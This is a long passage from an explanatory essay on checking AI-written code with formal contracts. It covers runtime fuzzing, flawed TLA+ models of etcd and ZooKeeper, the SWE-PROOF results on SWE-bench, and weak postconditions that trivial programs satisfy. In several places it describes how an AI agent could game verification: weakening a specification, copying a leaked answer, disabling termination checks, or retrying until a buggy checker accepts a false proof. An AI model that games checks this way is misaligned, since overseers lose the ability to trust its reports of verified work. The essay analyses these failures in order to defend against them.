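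The campaign found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory without checking that the sum fit in a 64-bit number. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and read up to n bytes into them. The runtime is ordinary C++ code, so no verifier had checked it for overflow. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared in April 2026.

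Claude also found that a small ZIP file with a false size could make lean-zip request several exabytes of memory and crash. The fault was in the archive reader, which is written in Lean but has no theorems about it. A user who heard only that the library was "verified" could easily have assumed that this covered the archive reader.

The absence of memory faults in the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean's design prevents most such faults even without a theorem about compression. But the campaign does show where to look for the remaining ones. *Keel* (2026), which presents a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, gives the same reason for fuzzing verified software. Fuzzing can test the compiler and memory behaviour that the proof assumes, though it cannot strengthen the proof itself.

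Compilers for verified languages also need testing. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that if a compiler silently produces wrong code, the guarantee is lost and neither code review nor verification will catch the error. Several groups, including his, have fuzzed both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. Unless the proof covers the compiled code, as it did for the 123 open-source libraries, the practical answer is to run ordinary tests on the finished program as well as verifying its source code.

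### A model that doesn't match the code

Much existing software is written in languages that no verifier supports well. Someone may instead write a simplified model of the program in a formal language and prove theorems about the model. If the model leaves out an error path or misstates the order of two steps, the proof can be valid and still not apply to the program.

*SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether language models can accurately model eleven real systems in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. One of the systems is the implementation of the Raft protocol in etcd, a distributed database. Its 2,159 lines of Go keep copies of the data consistent across servers.

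SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports what Claude produced when asked for a TLA+ model of etcd's Raft code. The model had valid syntax and ran without errors in TLC, which explores the states of a TLA+ model. But Claude had essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to etcd. A theorem proved about it would have applied to Raft as published rather than to etcd's code.

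Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, another distributed system, contained more specific errors. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each one keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The model kept the old votes too, so a server that changed its vote had two votes on record. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it first advances its own round counter. The model ignored such messages, which ruled out states that the real system enters in every round.

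States that exist only in the model mostly cause false alarms. States the model omits are more dangerous, because the proof does not cover them and the real system may fail in one.

The leading AI models had near-perfect scores for syntax, but their formal models averaged only about 46% for conformance to the code. To measure conformance, the team records real runs of the system and divides them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the formal model allows each step. This identifies the exact action that is wrong, but it cannot test code that never ran during the recording. For one lock, one action never occurred in the recording, so the formal model's version of it went untested.

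The team has since built Specula, an agent that specialises in TLA+, and reports that it gets full conformance scores on the current tasks. The same people built the agent and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, agents can probably write much better models than those behind the 46% average, provided someone checks the models against the code.

#### Mechanical translation and differential fuzzing

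The gap is smaller when a program, rather than a language model, translates the code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend a translator based on a precise definition of the source language, with one rule for each construct, such as an assignment or a loop. One can prove that each rule preserves the meaning of the code and then, by induction on the structure of programs, that the whole translation does. The correctness proof of the C compiler CompCert uses this kind of argument. Even without a proof, correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas a language model's mistakes have to be found and fixed separately each time.

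Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but others are taking the same approach. Lorica reports that Microsoft uses a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust code from SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, into a form that Lean can analyse. AI helps write the proofs, and experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

Differential fuzzing takes less effort and works for any model that can run. It feeds the same generated inputs to the model and the real program and compares the results. Donaldson and colleagues used it on a model of the rules by which browsers reject certain unsafe graphics programs. They generated examples from the model and checked whether the Chromium browser accepted and rejected the same ones. A disagreement shows that either the model or the browser is wrong, and a person has to work out which. Agreement on the generated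 inputs does not prove that the model and the program agree on all inputs.

Neither remedy is necessary if the agent writes new code directly in Dafny, Verus or Lean, because the proof is about the source code itself. That is a good reason to choose one of these languages for new components instead of writing a model afterwards.

### Faults in the checker

All these safeguards assume that the checker rejects false proofs. Proof checkers occasionally have faults that let false proofs through, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports fixes for three such faults that adversarial testing with AI had found.

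Donaldson argues for testing verification tools as critical software, but he is not fully convinced that their bugs are very dangerous in practice. His doubt is reasonable for proofs that people write in good faith, since an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a rare bug that would let a false theorem pass. His doubt is less reassuring when an agent tries many variations until the tool accepts one.

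Users can guard against faults in the checker by keeping it up to date, rechecking accepted proofs when a new version fixes a fault, and using more than one checker. A second checker is practical in Lean. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents an independent one that can check the whole of Lean's mathematics library and takes only 20% to 50% longer than the original. A second checker reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because two checkers can share a fault, particularly if one copies the other's design.

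## What a correct formal contract adds on real coding tasks

These safeguards are worth the work only if a formal contract leads to better code than a written request and some tests. Most verification benchmarks can't show whether it does, because they give the model a small, self-contained function with a contract already written. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses bug reports from real projects instead.

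The reports come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the set as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects, and the median fix adds only four lines and removes two.

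For each issue, agents that could see the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests wrote a formal specification in each of three systems. Nagini adds contracts to Python and passes the proof obligations to an SMT solver. Velvet is a small language inside Lean that also relies on a solver, and the third system is plain Lean, without a solver. For comparison, the agents wrote each specification in EARS, the structured English that Kiro uses for requirements.

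In all of these systems, each formal specification covers only the functions that the fix changes, not the whole Python project. It states the behavior of the functions they call as axioms, which the researchers tested by running the real code. A verified submission therefore has two parts, a formal implementation that the verifier checks and a Python patch that the hidden tests check. A panel of three language-model judges, rather than a proof, decides whether the two parts do the same thing.

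### From a bug report to an exact condition

One issue concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The user complained that for one style of histogram, the axis did not adjust to fit the whole plot. The cause was that Matplotlib calculated the plot's bounds from a simplified outline with some points missing. The Lean specification states what the bounds must be:

```
def problem_spec (verts : List (Rat × Rat))
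    (result : Option (Rat × Rat × Rat × Rat)) : Prop :=
  match result with
  | none => verts = []
  | some (xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax) =>
      verts ≠ [] ∧
      (∀ v ∈ verts, xmin ≤ v.1 ∧ v.1 ≤ xmax ∧
                    ymin ≤ v.2 ∧ v.2 ≤ ymax) ∧
      (∃ a ∈ verts, a.1 = xmin) ∧ (∃ b ∈ verts, b.1 = xmax) ∧
      (∃ c ∈ verts, c.2 = ymin) ∧ (∃ d ∈ verts, d.2 = ymax)
```

Here `verts` is the list of points in the outline. The result is the four edges of a box, or nothing if there are no points. The `∀` line requires every point to lie inside the box, and the `∃` lines require each edge to touch a point.

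For the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), the buggy calculation might drop the middle point and put the top edge at 1. That violates the `∀` line because (1, 5) is outside the box. Without the `∃` lines, a box from −1000 to 1000 in both directions would pass, and the histogram would be tiny. Together the conditions allow exactly one box for any list of points, just as the two postconditions of `Max` allow only one number. The box conditions don't cover how Matplotlib then uses the box to set the axis.

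### The settings and their results

Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues in several settings, which differed in what the agent received and what counted as a pass:

| What the agent has | What a pass requires | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | Tests | 85.0% (no specification) | | | |
| The issue only | Tests and audit | 58.2% (no specification) | | | |
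| A specification it writes itself | Tests | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| A specification it writes itself | Tests and check | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 57.2% |
| The location of the fix | Tests | 88.2% (no specification) | | | |
| The location, and a specification it writes itself | Tests and check | 92.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 64.6% |
| A correct specification | Tests | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
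| A correct specification | Tests and check | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 80.0% |

For the three formal systems, "check" means that the formal implementation passes verification and the judges agree that it matches the patch. EARS has no verifier, so its patches get the same kind of audit as the unaided agent's.

### Faults that the hidden tests missed

The unaided agent passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 issues. Another model then audited those patches for wrong behaviour that the tests had missed. A finding counted only if the model could write a test that the agent's patch failed and the maintainers' patch passed. The audit ruled out 134 patches and left 291, which lowered the share of issues solved by 26.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the passing patches, but 134 of 425 is 31.5%.

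The paper contradicts itself about this result. According to an appendix, nobody ran the audit on the unaided patches, but the main results include that audit. The size of the result is at least plausible, because when the agent wrote its own EARS document, the audit rejected 29% to 32% of the passing patches (the figure varies within the paper).

A more basic objection is that a bug can have several good fixes, so a patch that behaves differently from the maintainers' isn't necessarily defective. Ma and colleagues partly address this by requiring the auditing model to show that the patch violates the formal specification, and by discarding findings about behaviour that the task doesn't require. The specifications are also meant to accept correct code that differs from the maintainers', and in one documented case, a specification accepted a fix that performed its steps in a different order.

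However, the agents that wrote the specifications had seen the maintainers' fix. Where an issue leaves a choice open, the specification may require the maintainers' choice, so the audit would count a reasonable alternative as a fault. Some of the 134 patches may therefore be ones the user would have accepted. The audit can also miss faults, because a patch passes if the audit finds nothing or ends without a clear result. The exact rate is uncertain, but these results support the argument in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that passing a benchmark's tests is not enough to establish correctness.

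### The gain from a correct specification

With a correct formal specification, the agent passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of issues, about ten points more than without one. Part of that gain comes from learning which functions to change. Telling the agent only the location of the fix gave 88.2%, so the specification itself added 6.9 points on average. But in the appendix, four runs with only the location scored 91.4% to 93.0%, and four runs with a Nagini specification averaged 96.5%, a difference of about four points. By either estimate, the specification prevented more than half of the failures that remained once the agent knew the location.

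The gain over the unaided agent was largest on difficult issues. In the Nagini runs it was 5.8 points for fixes that should take a developer less than 15 minutes and 21.4 points for those that should take one to four hours. When a fix touched several files, the whole gain came from knowing the location.

Requiring a verified implementation as well as a passing patch lowered the results by only 0.9 points on average. The agents did not achieve this by weakening the specification. In the Nagini runs, they kept at least 99.9% of the supplied clauses, which fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models rarely weaken a formal contract they are given.

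The supplied specifications sometimes contained information missing from the issue. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, concerned a list of probability thresholds whose first entry could be greater than 1. The user suggested capping it at 1, but the maintainers set it to infinity, and the hidden tests require infinity. A correct specification must require it too, so an agent given the specification learns the answer, while an agent that follows the user's suggestion fails. Depending on the system, 11 to 37 of the 500 formal specifications contain such extra information, so Ma and colleagues regard the results with a supplied specification as an upper bound.

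That matters less to a person ordering work than to someone measuring the agent's ability. A contract is a good place to record decisions that the request left out. But the results only show what an agent can do after someone has made those decisions correctly.

#### Larger tasks

The gain disappeared on SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix adds or changes nine functions and 146 lines, compared with two functions and 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified. On 242 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the agent passed the tests on 61.2% whether or not it knew the location of the fix. With a formal specification, it passed on 55.8% to 59.9%, and when it wrote its own specification, it passed on about 50%.

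Ma and colleagues suggest that specifying the central behaviour makes the agent concentrate on one part of the edit and neglect the rest. That seems likely, because the specifications covered only about 1.2 functions per task on average. A contract for the most important function should therefore come with a description of the rest of the job.

The audit also rejected a much larger share of patches here. About 72% of the unaided agent's patches that passed the tests failed the audit, and only 17.4% of all its patches passed both.

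### Formal contracts and structured prose

With EARS documents, 97.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues had a patch that passed the tests, the highest share of any setting, but only 80.0% had one that also passed the audit. Ma and colleagues compare this 17.8-point drop with the 0.9-point drop in the formal systems and conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap that tests leave.

These results don't support that conclusion, because the two losses come from different checks. A model audited the EARS patches by trying to make the actual code fail. None of the formally verified submissions went through this audit. In the formal systems, the proof covered a separate implementation, and the judges who compared that implementation with the patch accepted 99.3% of the pairs they saw. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the difference does not show that structured prose is a weaker way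 to specify behaviour.

It is fairer to compare settings in which the code went through the same audit. The unaided agent passed both the tests and the audit on 58.2% of issues, and the agent with an EARS document did so on 80.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding figures were 17.4% and 31.4%, and the EARS document raised the pass rate on the tests alone from 61.2% to 73.1%. A precise prose description helped, even though nothing could automatically check the code against it.

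One reason may be that prose can easily cover more. When the web framework Django deletes an object from the database, it should also clear the identifier on the copy in memory. A shortcut for simple objects skipped that step, and the fix is a single line. The Velvet contract has two postconditions:

- The identifier is empty afterwards.
- The number of deleted objects that the function reports equals the number it received from the database operation.

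The EARS document has thirteen criteria. One requires the code to clear the identifier only after the deletion, so that a failed deletion doesn't leave the object without an identifier. Another forbids any extra database query. The Velvet contract cannot detect an extra query because it doesn't include the database. The Nagini contract can, but only by representing permission to delete as something the function can use only once, which makes the contract much longer.

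A formal contract lets a machine reject code that violates it, while prose can state requirements that would take a lot of work to formalise. Giving an agent both would make sense, although no setting in the study combined a formal specification with an EARS document.

### Specifications that the agent writes itself

An agent that wrote its own formal specification did no better than the unaided agent. Over four Nagini runs, it passed the tests on 84.8% of issues on average, compared with 85.1% without a specification, and it used more than twice as many input tokens. This is unsurprising, because the agent had no new information about what the user wanted. When it had to submit both a patch and a verified implementation, it edited the project's code first about three quarters of the time. In those cases, its specification mostly described a decision it had already made.

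To find out what was wrong with these specifications, Ma and colleagues also had the agent write only a specification and an implementation that satisfied it. Three language-model auditors checked each specification for five properties, and a majority had to accept all five. The auditors could run code through the verifier and test the axioms on the real functions.

| Result of the audit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
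|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on all five properties | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Fails: an axiom is false or covers code that the fix changes | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Fails: a precondition excludes legitimate inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Fails: correct code cannot satisfy it | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Fails: faulty versions of the functions it covers can satisfy it | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Fails: it is not faithful to the issue | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

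On average, about 56% of the specifications passed and 42.5% were unfaithful, meaning they left out some of the behaviour the issue required. Such a specification can describe every function it covers exactly and still be too weak for the task, because it accepts programs that get the rest wrong. Verification did not expose these omissions. In each of four Nagini runs, the agent's implementation satisfied its own specification on at least 499 of the 500 issues.

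The results also varied from run to run. Of the issues, 24% got an acceptable specification in all four runs, 49% in only some, and 28% in none. Asking for several specifications per issue could therefore help, provided someone has a reliable way to choose among them.

A patch is more likely to fail its tests when auditors reject the specification written with it. Ma and colleagues had auditors review specifications that agents had written along with patches. The auditors did not see the patches or their test results. Averaged over the three formal systems, they rejected 92.3% of the specifications whose patches failed the tests and 50.5% of those whose patches passed. In the Nagini runs, 22.3% of patches failed when the auditors had rejected the specification, compared with 2.1% when they had accepted it.

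Some of this difference probably reflects the difficulty of the issue, since a hard issue can lead to both a poor specification and a poor patch. Ma and colleagues point out that the audit also rejects many specifications whose patches pass, so it isn't simply measuring success, but difficulty could still explain part of the difference. The audit also depends on language models, which disagreed with one another on about one specification in six.

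#### A wrong return value that verified

One of Django's form widgets lets a user choose a day, month and year. If someone submitted the year 1234567821345678, Python raised an `OverflowError` and the page crashed. For invalid dates that raise a `ValueError`, the code already joined the submitted values into a string. The agent extended this to `OverflowError`, so its version returns `1234567821345678-1-1` for January 1 of that year.

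The agent then wrote a Nagini specification for the function, which represents the result as a pair of numbers. The first number records whether the function formatted a date or fell back on its error handling, and the second stands for the formatted date. The postconditions amount to this:

| Can Python construct the date? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | Must represent the formatted date |
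| No | 1 | Can be anything |

When the date is invalid, the contract therefore requires the function to return something without crashing, but places no condition on the text.

The implementation passed verification on the first attempt, in 27 seconds. The agent also ran the widget's existing tests, confirmed that the crash was gone, and checked case by case that its patch matched its specification. The patch still failed the hidden tests, because Django's own fix returns `0-0-0` when the year is too large and the agent's patch returns different text. Verification would have succeeded just as easily whatever text the agent had chosen.

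In a separate run, another agent wrote only a specification for the same issue and also left out the text the function returns. All three auditors rejected the specification as unfaithful. A faithful one would have to represent the returned text and state what it should be. But the passages of the bug report that Ma and colleagues quote describe only the crash, not what the function should return instead, so an agent that noticed the gap would have had to ask for the correct text or guess it.

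### Changes that no contract can observe

For 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or about 8%, Ma and colleagues could not build a useful formal specification in any of the three systems. A contract of this kind constrains the values that a function computes, and these tasks changed something else:

- Sixteen renamed code or moved it. One gave six commands in the browser qutebrowser a `cmd-` prefix, for example.
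- Two changed how other code calls a function, such as by removing a parameter.
- Two changed an internal representation, such as replacing a list with a tuple that has the same contents.
- Two changed effects outside the computed values. In one, part of the automation tool Ansible stopped accepting a handle for standard input.

In these cases, any contract on the computed values that accepts the new code also accepts the old code, so an agent could satisfy it without changing anything. A more powerful prover would not help, but simpler checks can detect the change. A type checker can report a missing name or a call with the wrong parameters, and the projects' ordinary tests could distinguish the old code from the new in all 22 tasks.

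## Postconditions that a trivial program satisfies

Unlike those 22 tasks, most tasks change what a function computes, so a contract can require the change. But if the postcondition is too weak, a trivial program such as `return 0` still passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the more general risk that code can verify against a specification too weak to capture the intended behaviour. Trivial programs are the extreme case, and an exact test exists for the two simplest kinds.

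### Constant programs and unchanged inputs

Write pre(x) for the precondition on an input x, and post(x, y) for the postcondition that relates x to an output y. A program that always returns the same value passes if

∃c ∀x: pre(x) ⇒ post(x, c)

that is, if some single value c meets the postcondition for every permitted input. A program that returns its input unchanged passes if

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ post(x, x)

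This second condition only makes sense when the input and output have the same type. If a function takes several arguments, the test applies to each argument that has the output's type.

Swapping ∃c and ∀x gives a much weaker condition, that every permitted input has some acceptable output. Any usable contract must meet this condition, and the full sorting contract does because every list has a sorted version. But no constant program satisfies the sorting contract, because no single list contains the same elements as both [1] and [2]. A program that returns its input also fails, since [2, 1] is not in order.

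*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) classifies contracts by which outputs they allow for each input. It calls a contract strong if every permitted input has exactly one allowed output, weak if some permitted input has more than one, infeasible if some permitted input has none, and vacuous if no inputs are permitted. "Weak" here refers only to the number of allowed outputs, while whether a contract is too weak depends on what the user wanted. A program that always returns the same output satisfies a contract if that output is allowed for every permitted input. A strong contract allows this only if it describes a constant function, in which case the constant program is a correct implementation.

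A contract can exclude both kinds of trivial program and still be too weak. The official guide to Dafny builds a contract for the absolute value of x one clause at a time. With only `ensures 0 <= y`, the program `y := 0` passes. The guide then adds `ensures 0 <= x ==> y == x`, which requires the right answer when x is at least 0. No constant passes both clauses, because x = 1 and x = 2 need different outputs. Returning x fails the first clause for x = −1. But a program that returns x when x is at least 0 and returns 0 otherwise still passes, because for negative x the contract requires only that y be at least 0. A third clause, `ensures x < 0 ==> y == -x`, requires the right answer for negative numbers too.

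### Counting the outputs that a sorting contract allows

Sorting shows how much each clause contributes. Take the input [2, 1, 2], and consider only outputs that use the values 1 to 3 and have at most three elements. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such lists. (Without these limits, a contract that requires only order allows infinitely many outputs.)

| Postcondition | Outputs allowed | A wrong program that passes | Its output |
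|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 20 | Return the empty list | [] |
| In order, same length | 10 | Return as many 1s as the input has elements | [1, 1, 1] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | 2 | Sort the distinct values, then repeat the smallest to fill the length | [1, 1, 2] |
| In order, same count of each value | 1 | None | |

The 20 sorted lists are the empty list, three lists of one element, six of two and ten of three. Of those ten, only [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] contain exactly the values 1 and 2, and of these two, only [1, 2, 2] contains 2 twice.

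Requiring the output to be in order, the clause most people would write first, excludes only half of the 40 lists. The two formal tests miss the program that returns a row of 1s. It is neither constant nor a copy of the input, but it does no sorting, because its output depends only on the input's length. The third program has to do most of the sorting before it goes wrong, so a wrong result is more likely to come from an accidental bug than from a shortcut.

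Silva and colleagues found similar gaps when two of them inspected short Dafny methods. Some contracts specified the length of a collection but not its elements, others specified the elements but not their order, and some only set loose bounds on a number.

### Weak contracts and the programs that satisfy them

#### A bound with no link to the input

One of the contracts that Silva and colleagues examined is for a function about ladders. Given the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, it should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top:

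```
method AddMinimumRungs(rungs: array<int>, dist: int) returns (result: int)
  // The preconditions, in words: there is at least one rung, the heights
  // are positive and strictly increasing, and the longest step is positive.
  ensures result >= 0
```

The postcondition doesn't mention the ladder, so the program `result := 0` satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the right answer is 462. The contract still looks thorough because its preconditions are careful and complete.

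Adding more clauses does not necessarily help. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, give an example from FVAPPS, the collection that the vericoding benchmark scored separately because of its weaker specifications. A candidate wants every voter's support at the lowest cost. Each voter either takes a payment or votes for free once enough others have joined. The specification consists of four Lean theorems about the answer:

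- It is at least 0.
- It is no more than the cost of paying everyone.
- It is 0 if no voter needs any others to join first.
- It is 0 for one particular voter of that kind.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies all four. The first theorem adds nothing, because the function returns a natural number, which is never negative. The last two are special cases in which 0 is the correct answer. Adding one example with a different answer would have excluded every constant program. For example, a lone voter who charges 5 coins unless there is already another supporter must be paid, so the correct answer is 5.

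#### A search that never claims success

The Dafny guide has a function that looks for a number in an array and returns its position. With shorter names, its first postcondition is:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures i >= 0 ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == x
```

A negative result means "not found". The guide invites the reader to satisfy the contract with one statement, and `i := -1` does it. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a program that never reports a position never has to justify one. The contract also needs the other direction:

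```
  ensures i < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != x
```

Faria and colleagues describe an even weaker postcondition for binary search, `0 <= idx < a.Length ==> a[idx] == x`. It restricts the result only when `idx` is a valid position, so the function can also return 1,000 for an array of four elements, and a caller that checks for −1 would treat this as a successful search.

Any contract that restricts only the positive answer has the same gap. If a login function's contract requires only that every successful login used the right password, a function that refuses everyone satisfies it. Similarly, a parser that rejects every file satisfies a contract that requires it to accept only well-formed files.

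#### A precondition that no input meets

If pre(x) is false for every x, then pre(x) ⇒ post(x, y) is true whatever the program returns, so every program that terminates passes. One exercise in the Dafny guide is to find a precondition that makes the absolute value method verify when its body is replaced with `y := x + 1` and its complete contract is kept. For x ≥ 0, the contract requires x + 1 = x, which is impossible. For negative x, it requires x + 1 = −x, which gives x = −½, not an integer. The method therefore verifies only with a precondition that excludes every integer, such as `requires 2 * x == -1`. In the same exercise, the body `y := x + 2` verifies with `requires x == -1`, which permits only one input.

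The contradiction can be less obvious than `2 * x == -1`. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026), in which a model translated a deliberately false claim into Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

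Preconditions that are each plausible on their own can also conflict. For example, a function might require a list of at least ten whole numbers between 1 and 9, in strictly increasing order, but no such list exists. A verifier would still report success because it never calls the function, whereas a run-time contract would expose the mistake by failing at the first call.

#### A round trip that does nothing

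To illustrate how a proof assistant states properties of code, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, use the fact that reversing a list twice gives back the original. As a specification of reversal, that property would accept this:

```
def rev (l : List Int) : List Int := l

theorem rev_rev (l : List Int) : rev (rev l) = l := rfl
```

The function returns its input, and Lean accepts the one-word proof `rfl` because both sides are the same by definition. A function that negates every number also passes. To specify reversal, a contract has to describe a single call by stating that the output has the same length n as the input and that its element at position i is the input's element at position n − 1 − i.

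#### No limit on what may change

A function can sometimes meet its postcondition by changing the data that the postcondition refers to. This version of `Find` has both of the clauses that a search needs:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  modifies a
  ensures i >= 0 ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == x
  ensures i < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != x
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
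  a[0] := x;
  return 0;
}
```

A trivial search function writes the target number into the array's first position and reports finding it there, without searching. The postconditions hold because they refer to the array as it is when the function returns.

According to Dafny's quick reference, the `modifies` clause lists the existing objects that a method may update. Without `modifies a`, Dafny would reject the assignment, so the risk is a `modifies` clause that permits too much. A method that sorts an array in place needs that permission, which is why its postcondition uses `old`. Silva and colleagues count the final state of everything a method may modify as part of its output. By that definition, the contract above allows many outputs, even if the method returns the right position.

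#### A loop that never ends

In Dafny, the setting `decreases *` switches off the proof that the code ends, which leaves only partial correctness. The following then passes for any definition of `fib`:

```
method ComputeFib(n: nat) returns (b: nat)
  ensures b == fib(n)
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The mistake can be accidental. According to the Dafny guide, if someone forgets to write a loop's body, all its invariants still hold, because a loop that changes nothing preserves whatever was true before it. Only the termination check catches the omission. Faria and colleagues treat `decreases *`, which turns that check off, as cheating and instruct their models not to use it. Dafny permits it on a loop only if the method's contract has it too, so locking a contract that lacks it also prevents an agent from adding it to a loop.

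#### A model too coarse for the task

A contract often describes real data in a simplified form, and the simplification can remove the very detail that the function should change. Suppose a function must capitalise names, and its author wants to make sure that it doesn't alter any letters otherwise:

```
method Capitalise(s: string) returns (r: string)
  ensures Lower(r) == Lower(s)
```

`Lower` converts text to lower case, so the contract ignores the difference between "ada" and "Ada", and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The Nagini contract for Django's date widget had the same fault, since any text satisfied it when the date was invalid. The formal model of ZooKeeper that kept old votes also had this fault, because it stored votes in a set, which doesn't record that a new vote replaces the old one.

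### Contracts that contain the answer

The opposite fault is a contract that states the answer so explicitly that a program can copy it. Gloeckle and colleagues call this specification leakage. In one of their experiments, a function had to count the numbers in a list below a threshold. The postcondition amounted to this:

```
ensures result - count = 0 ∧ count - result = 0
```

Here `count` stands for a one-line expression that counts the numbers in the list that are below the threshold. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the first equation means that `result` is at most `count` and the second that it is at least `count`. The model's program was the same expression.

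Leakage ruins a test of a model's ability, because the model doesn't have to devise an algorithm and the proof is almost immediate. Thakur and colleagues try to prevent it by writing specifications that Lean cannot simply evaluate. In one task, a function must return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. When the specification was a single equivalence, GPT-4o copied the right-hand side into its code and completed the proof in a few steps by expanding definitions. When the specification split the equivalence into four implications, GPT-4o wrote different code and its proof failed.

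Gloeckle and colleagues consider this an incomplete remedy. For example, the benchmark specifies Fibonacci numbers with a set of rules from which a model can easily reconstruct the recursive function. They allow contracts to leak the implementation, but require the program to compute its result with loops and basic operations, and use a language model to check that it does. For some tasks, leakage is unavoidable. Thakur and colleagues note that a specification of the MD5 checksum has to describe the exact computation, because the checksum is defined only by that computation.

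A contract that contains the answer can still be useful to someone who wants working code. The Dafny guide defines `fib` as a short recursive function that closely follows the mathematical definition, then proves that a fast loop returns the same value. For n = 50, the recursive function makes about 40 billion calls, while the loop takes 49 passes. The user can easily check the definition by reading it and leave the efficient program to the agent. However, the postcondition `b == fib(n)` doesn't require efficiency, so an agent could just return `fib(n)`. Declaring the function `ghost`, so that only the verifier can use it, prevents the direct call, but the agent could still copy the function's text into its own program.

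A mistake in the helper function is more serious. If the user wanted values equal to the threshold to count, a contract that uses `<` is wrong, and a program that copies the `<` will still pass verification. Someone should run the helper on a few inputs with known answers, including one exactly at the threshold.

### Why authors write weak postconditions

Some clauses are much easier to write than others. Course notes from the University of Maryland begin a specification of linear search with two comments, which say that the function returns the key's index if it finds the key and −1 if the key is not in the array. The notes call the first comment easy to translate into Dafny. It concerns one element, while the second concerns all of them and needs a `forall`. If the author writes only the easy clause, `i := -1` satisfies the contract.

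In the ladder example, "minimum" is the hard part to specify. A full contract would have to state that the climber can reach the top with that many extra rungs and that no smaller number would be enough, wherever the rungs go. Writing `result >= 0` takes only a few seconds. It is also true, and people describing a program they have in mind tend to list things that are true of it. The Dafny guide introduces `0 <= y` this way, as a property that "we observe" about the absolute value. A better way to find the missing clauses is to think of wrong results and ask which clause excludes each one.

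Weak postconditions are also easier to prove. For `result >= 0`, Dafny needs little more than an invariant that the running total never becomes negative. To prove that the total is the minimum, the author would have to show that every alternative with fewer rungs fails. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for a successful proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, and people with a deadline have a similar incentive.

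The benchmark VeriEquivBench, the source of the ladder contract, offers some evidence for this. Silva and colleagues report that a language model first translated each task into a specification without having to prove anything, then wrote a second specification together with code that had to verify. Among the methods they analysed, the second specifications were less likely to determine a unique output. The model had different material in the two steps, so the need for a proof may not be the only cause.

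The last reason is that a correct program does not reveal a weak postcondition, because a program that satisfies the full postcondition also satisfies every weaker version. Silva and colleagues recount a case from IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Its code made sure that each client request took effect exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. Because the code was correct, nobody had a reason to look for the missing clause. When Pedro Fonseca and colleagues removed the code that discarded repeated requests, the system still verified. In a bank, the same change could turn one withdrawal into two.

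A reassuring name can also hide a weak postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) describes a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a postcondition called `MaxCorrect`. The definition of `MaxCorrect` accepts any output that isn't negative, so returning 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. If lists can contain negative numbers, it is also too strong, because it rejects −3 as the maximum of [−5, −3]. A reviewer who reads only the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)` would notice neither mistake.

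### Tasks with more than one right answer

Requiring every contract to allow exactly one output, as the contract for sorting integers does, is the wrong remedy because many tasks have several right answers. Suppose a build tool has to put three jobs in order: compile a library, compile a program that uses the library, and generate the documentation. The library must come before the program, and the documentation can go anywhere, so there are three valid orders, each called a topological order. The contract should require every job to appear once and after all the jobs it depends on. If it required one particular order, it would reject correct programs with no benefit to the user.

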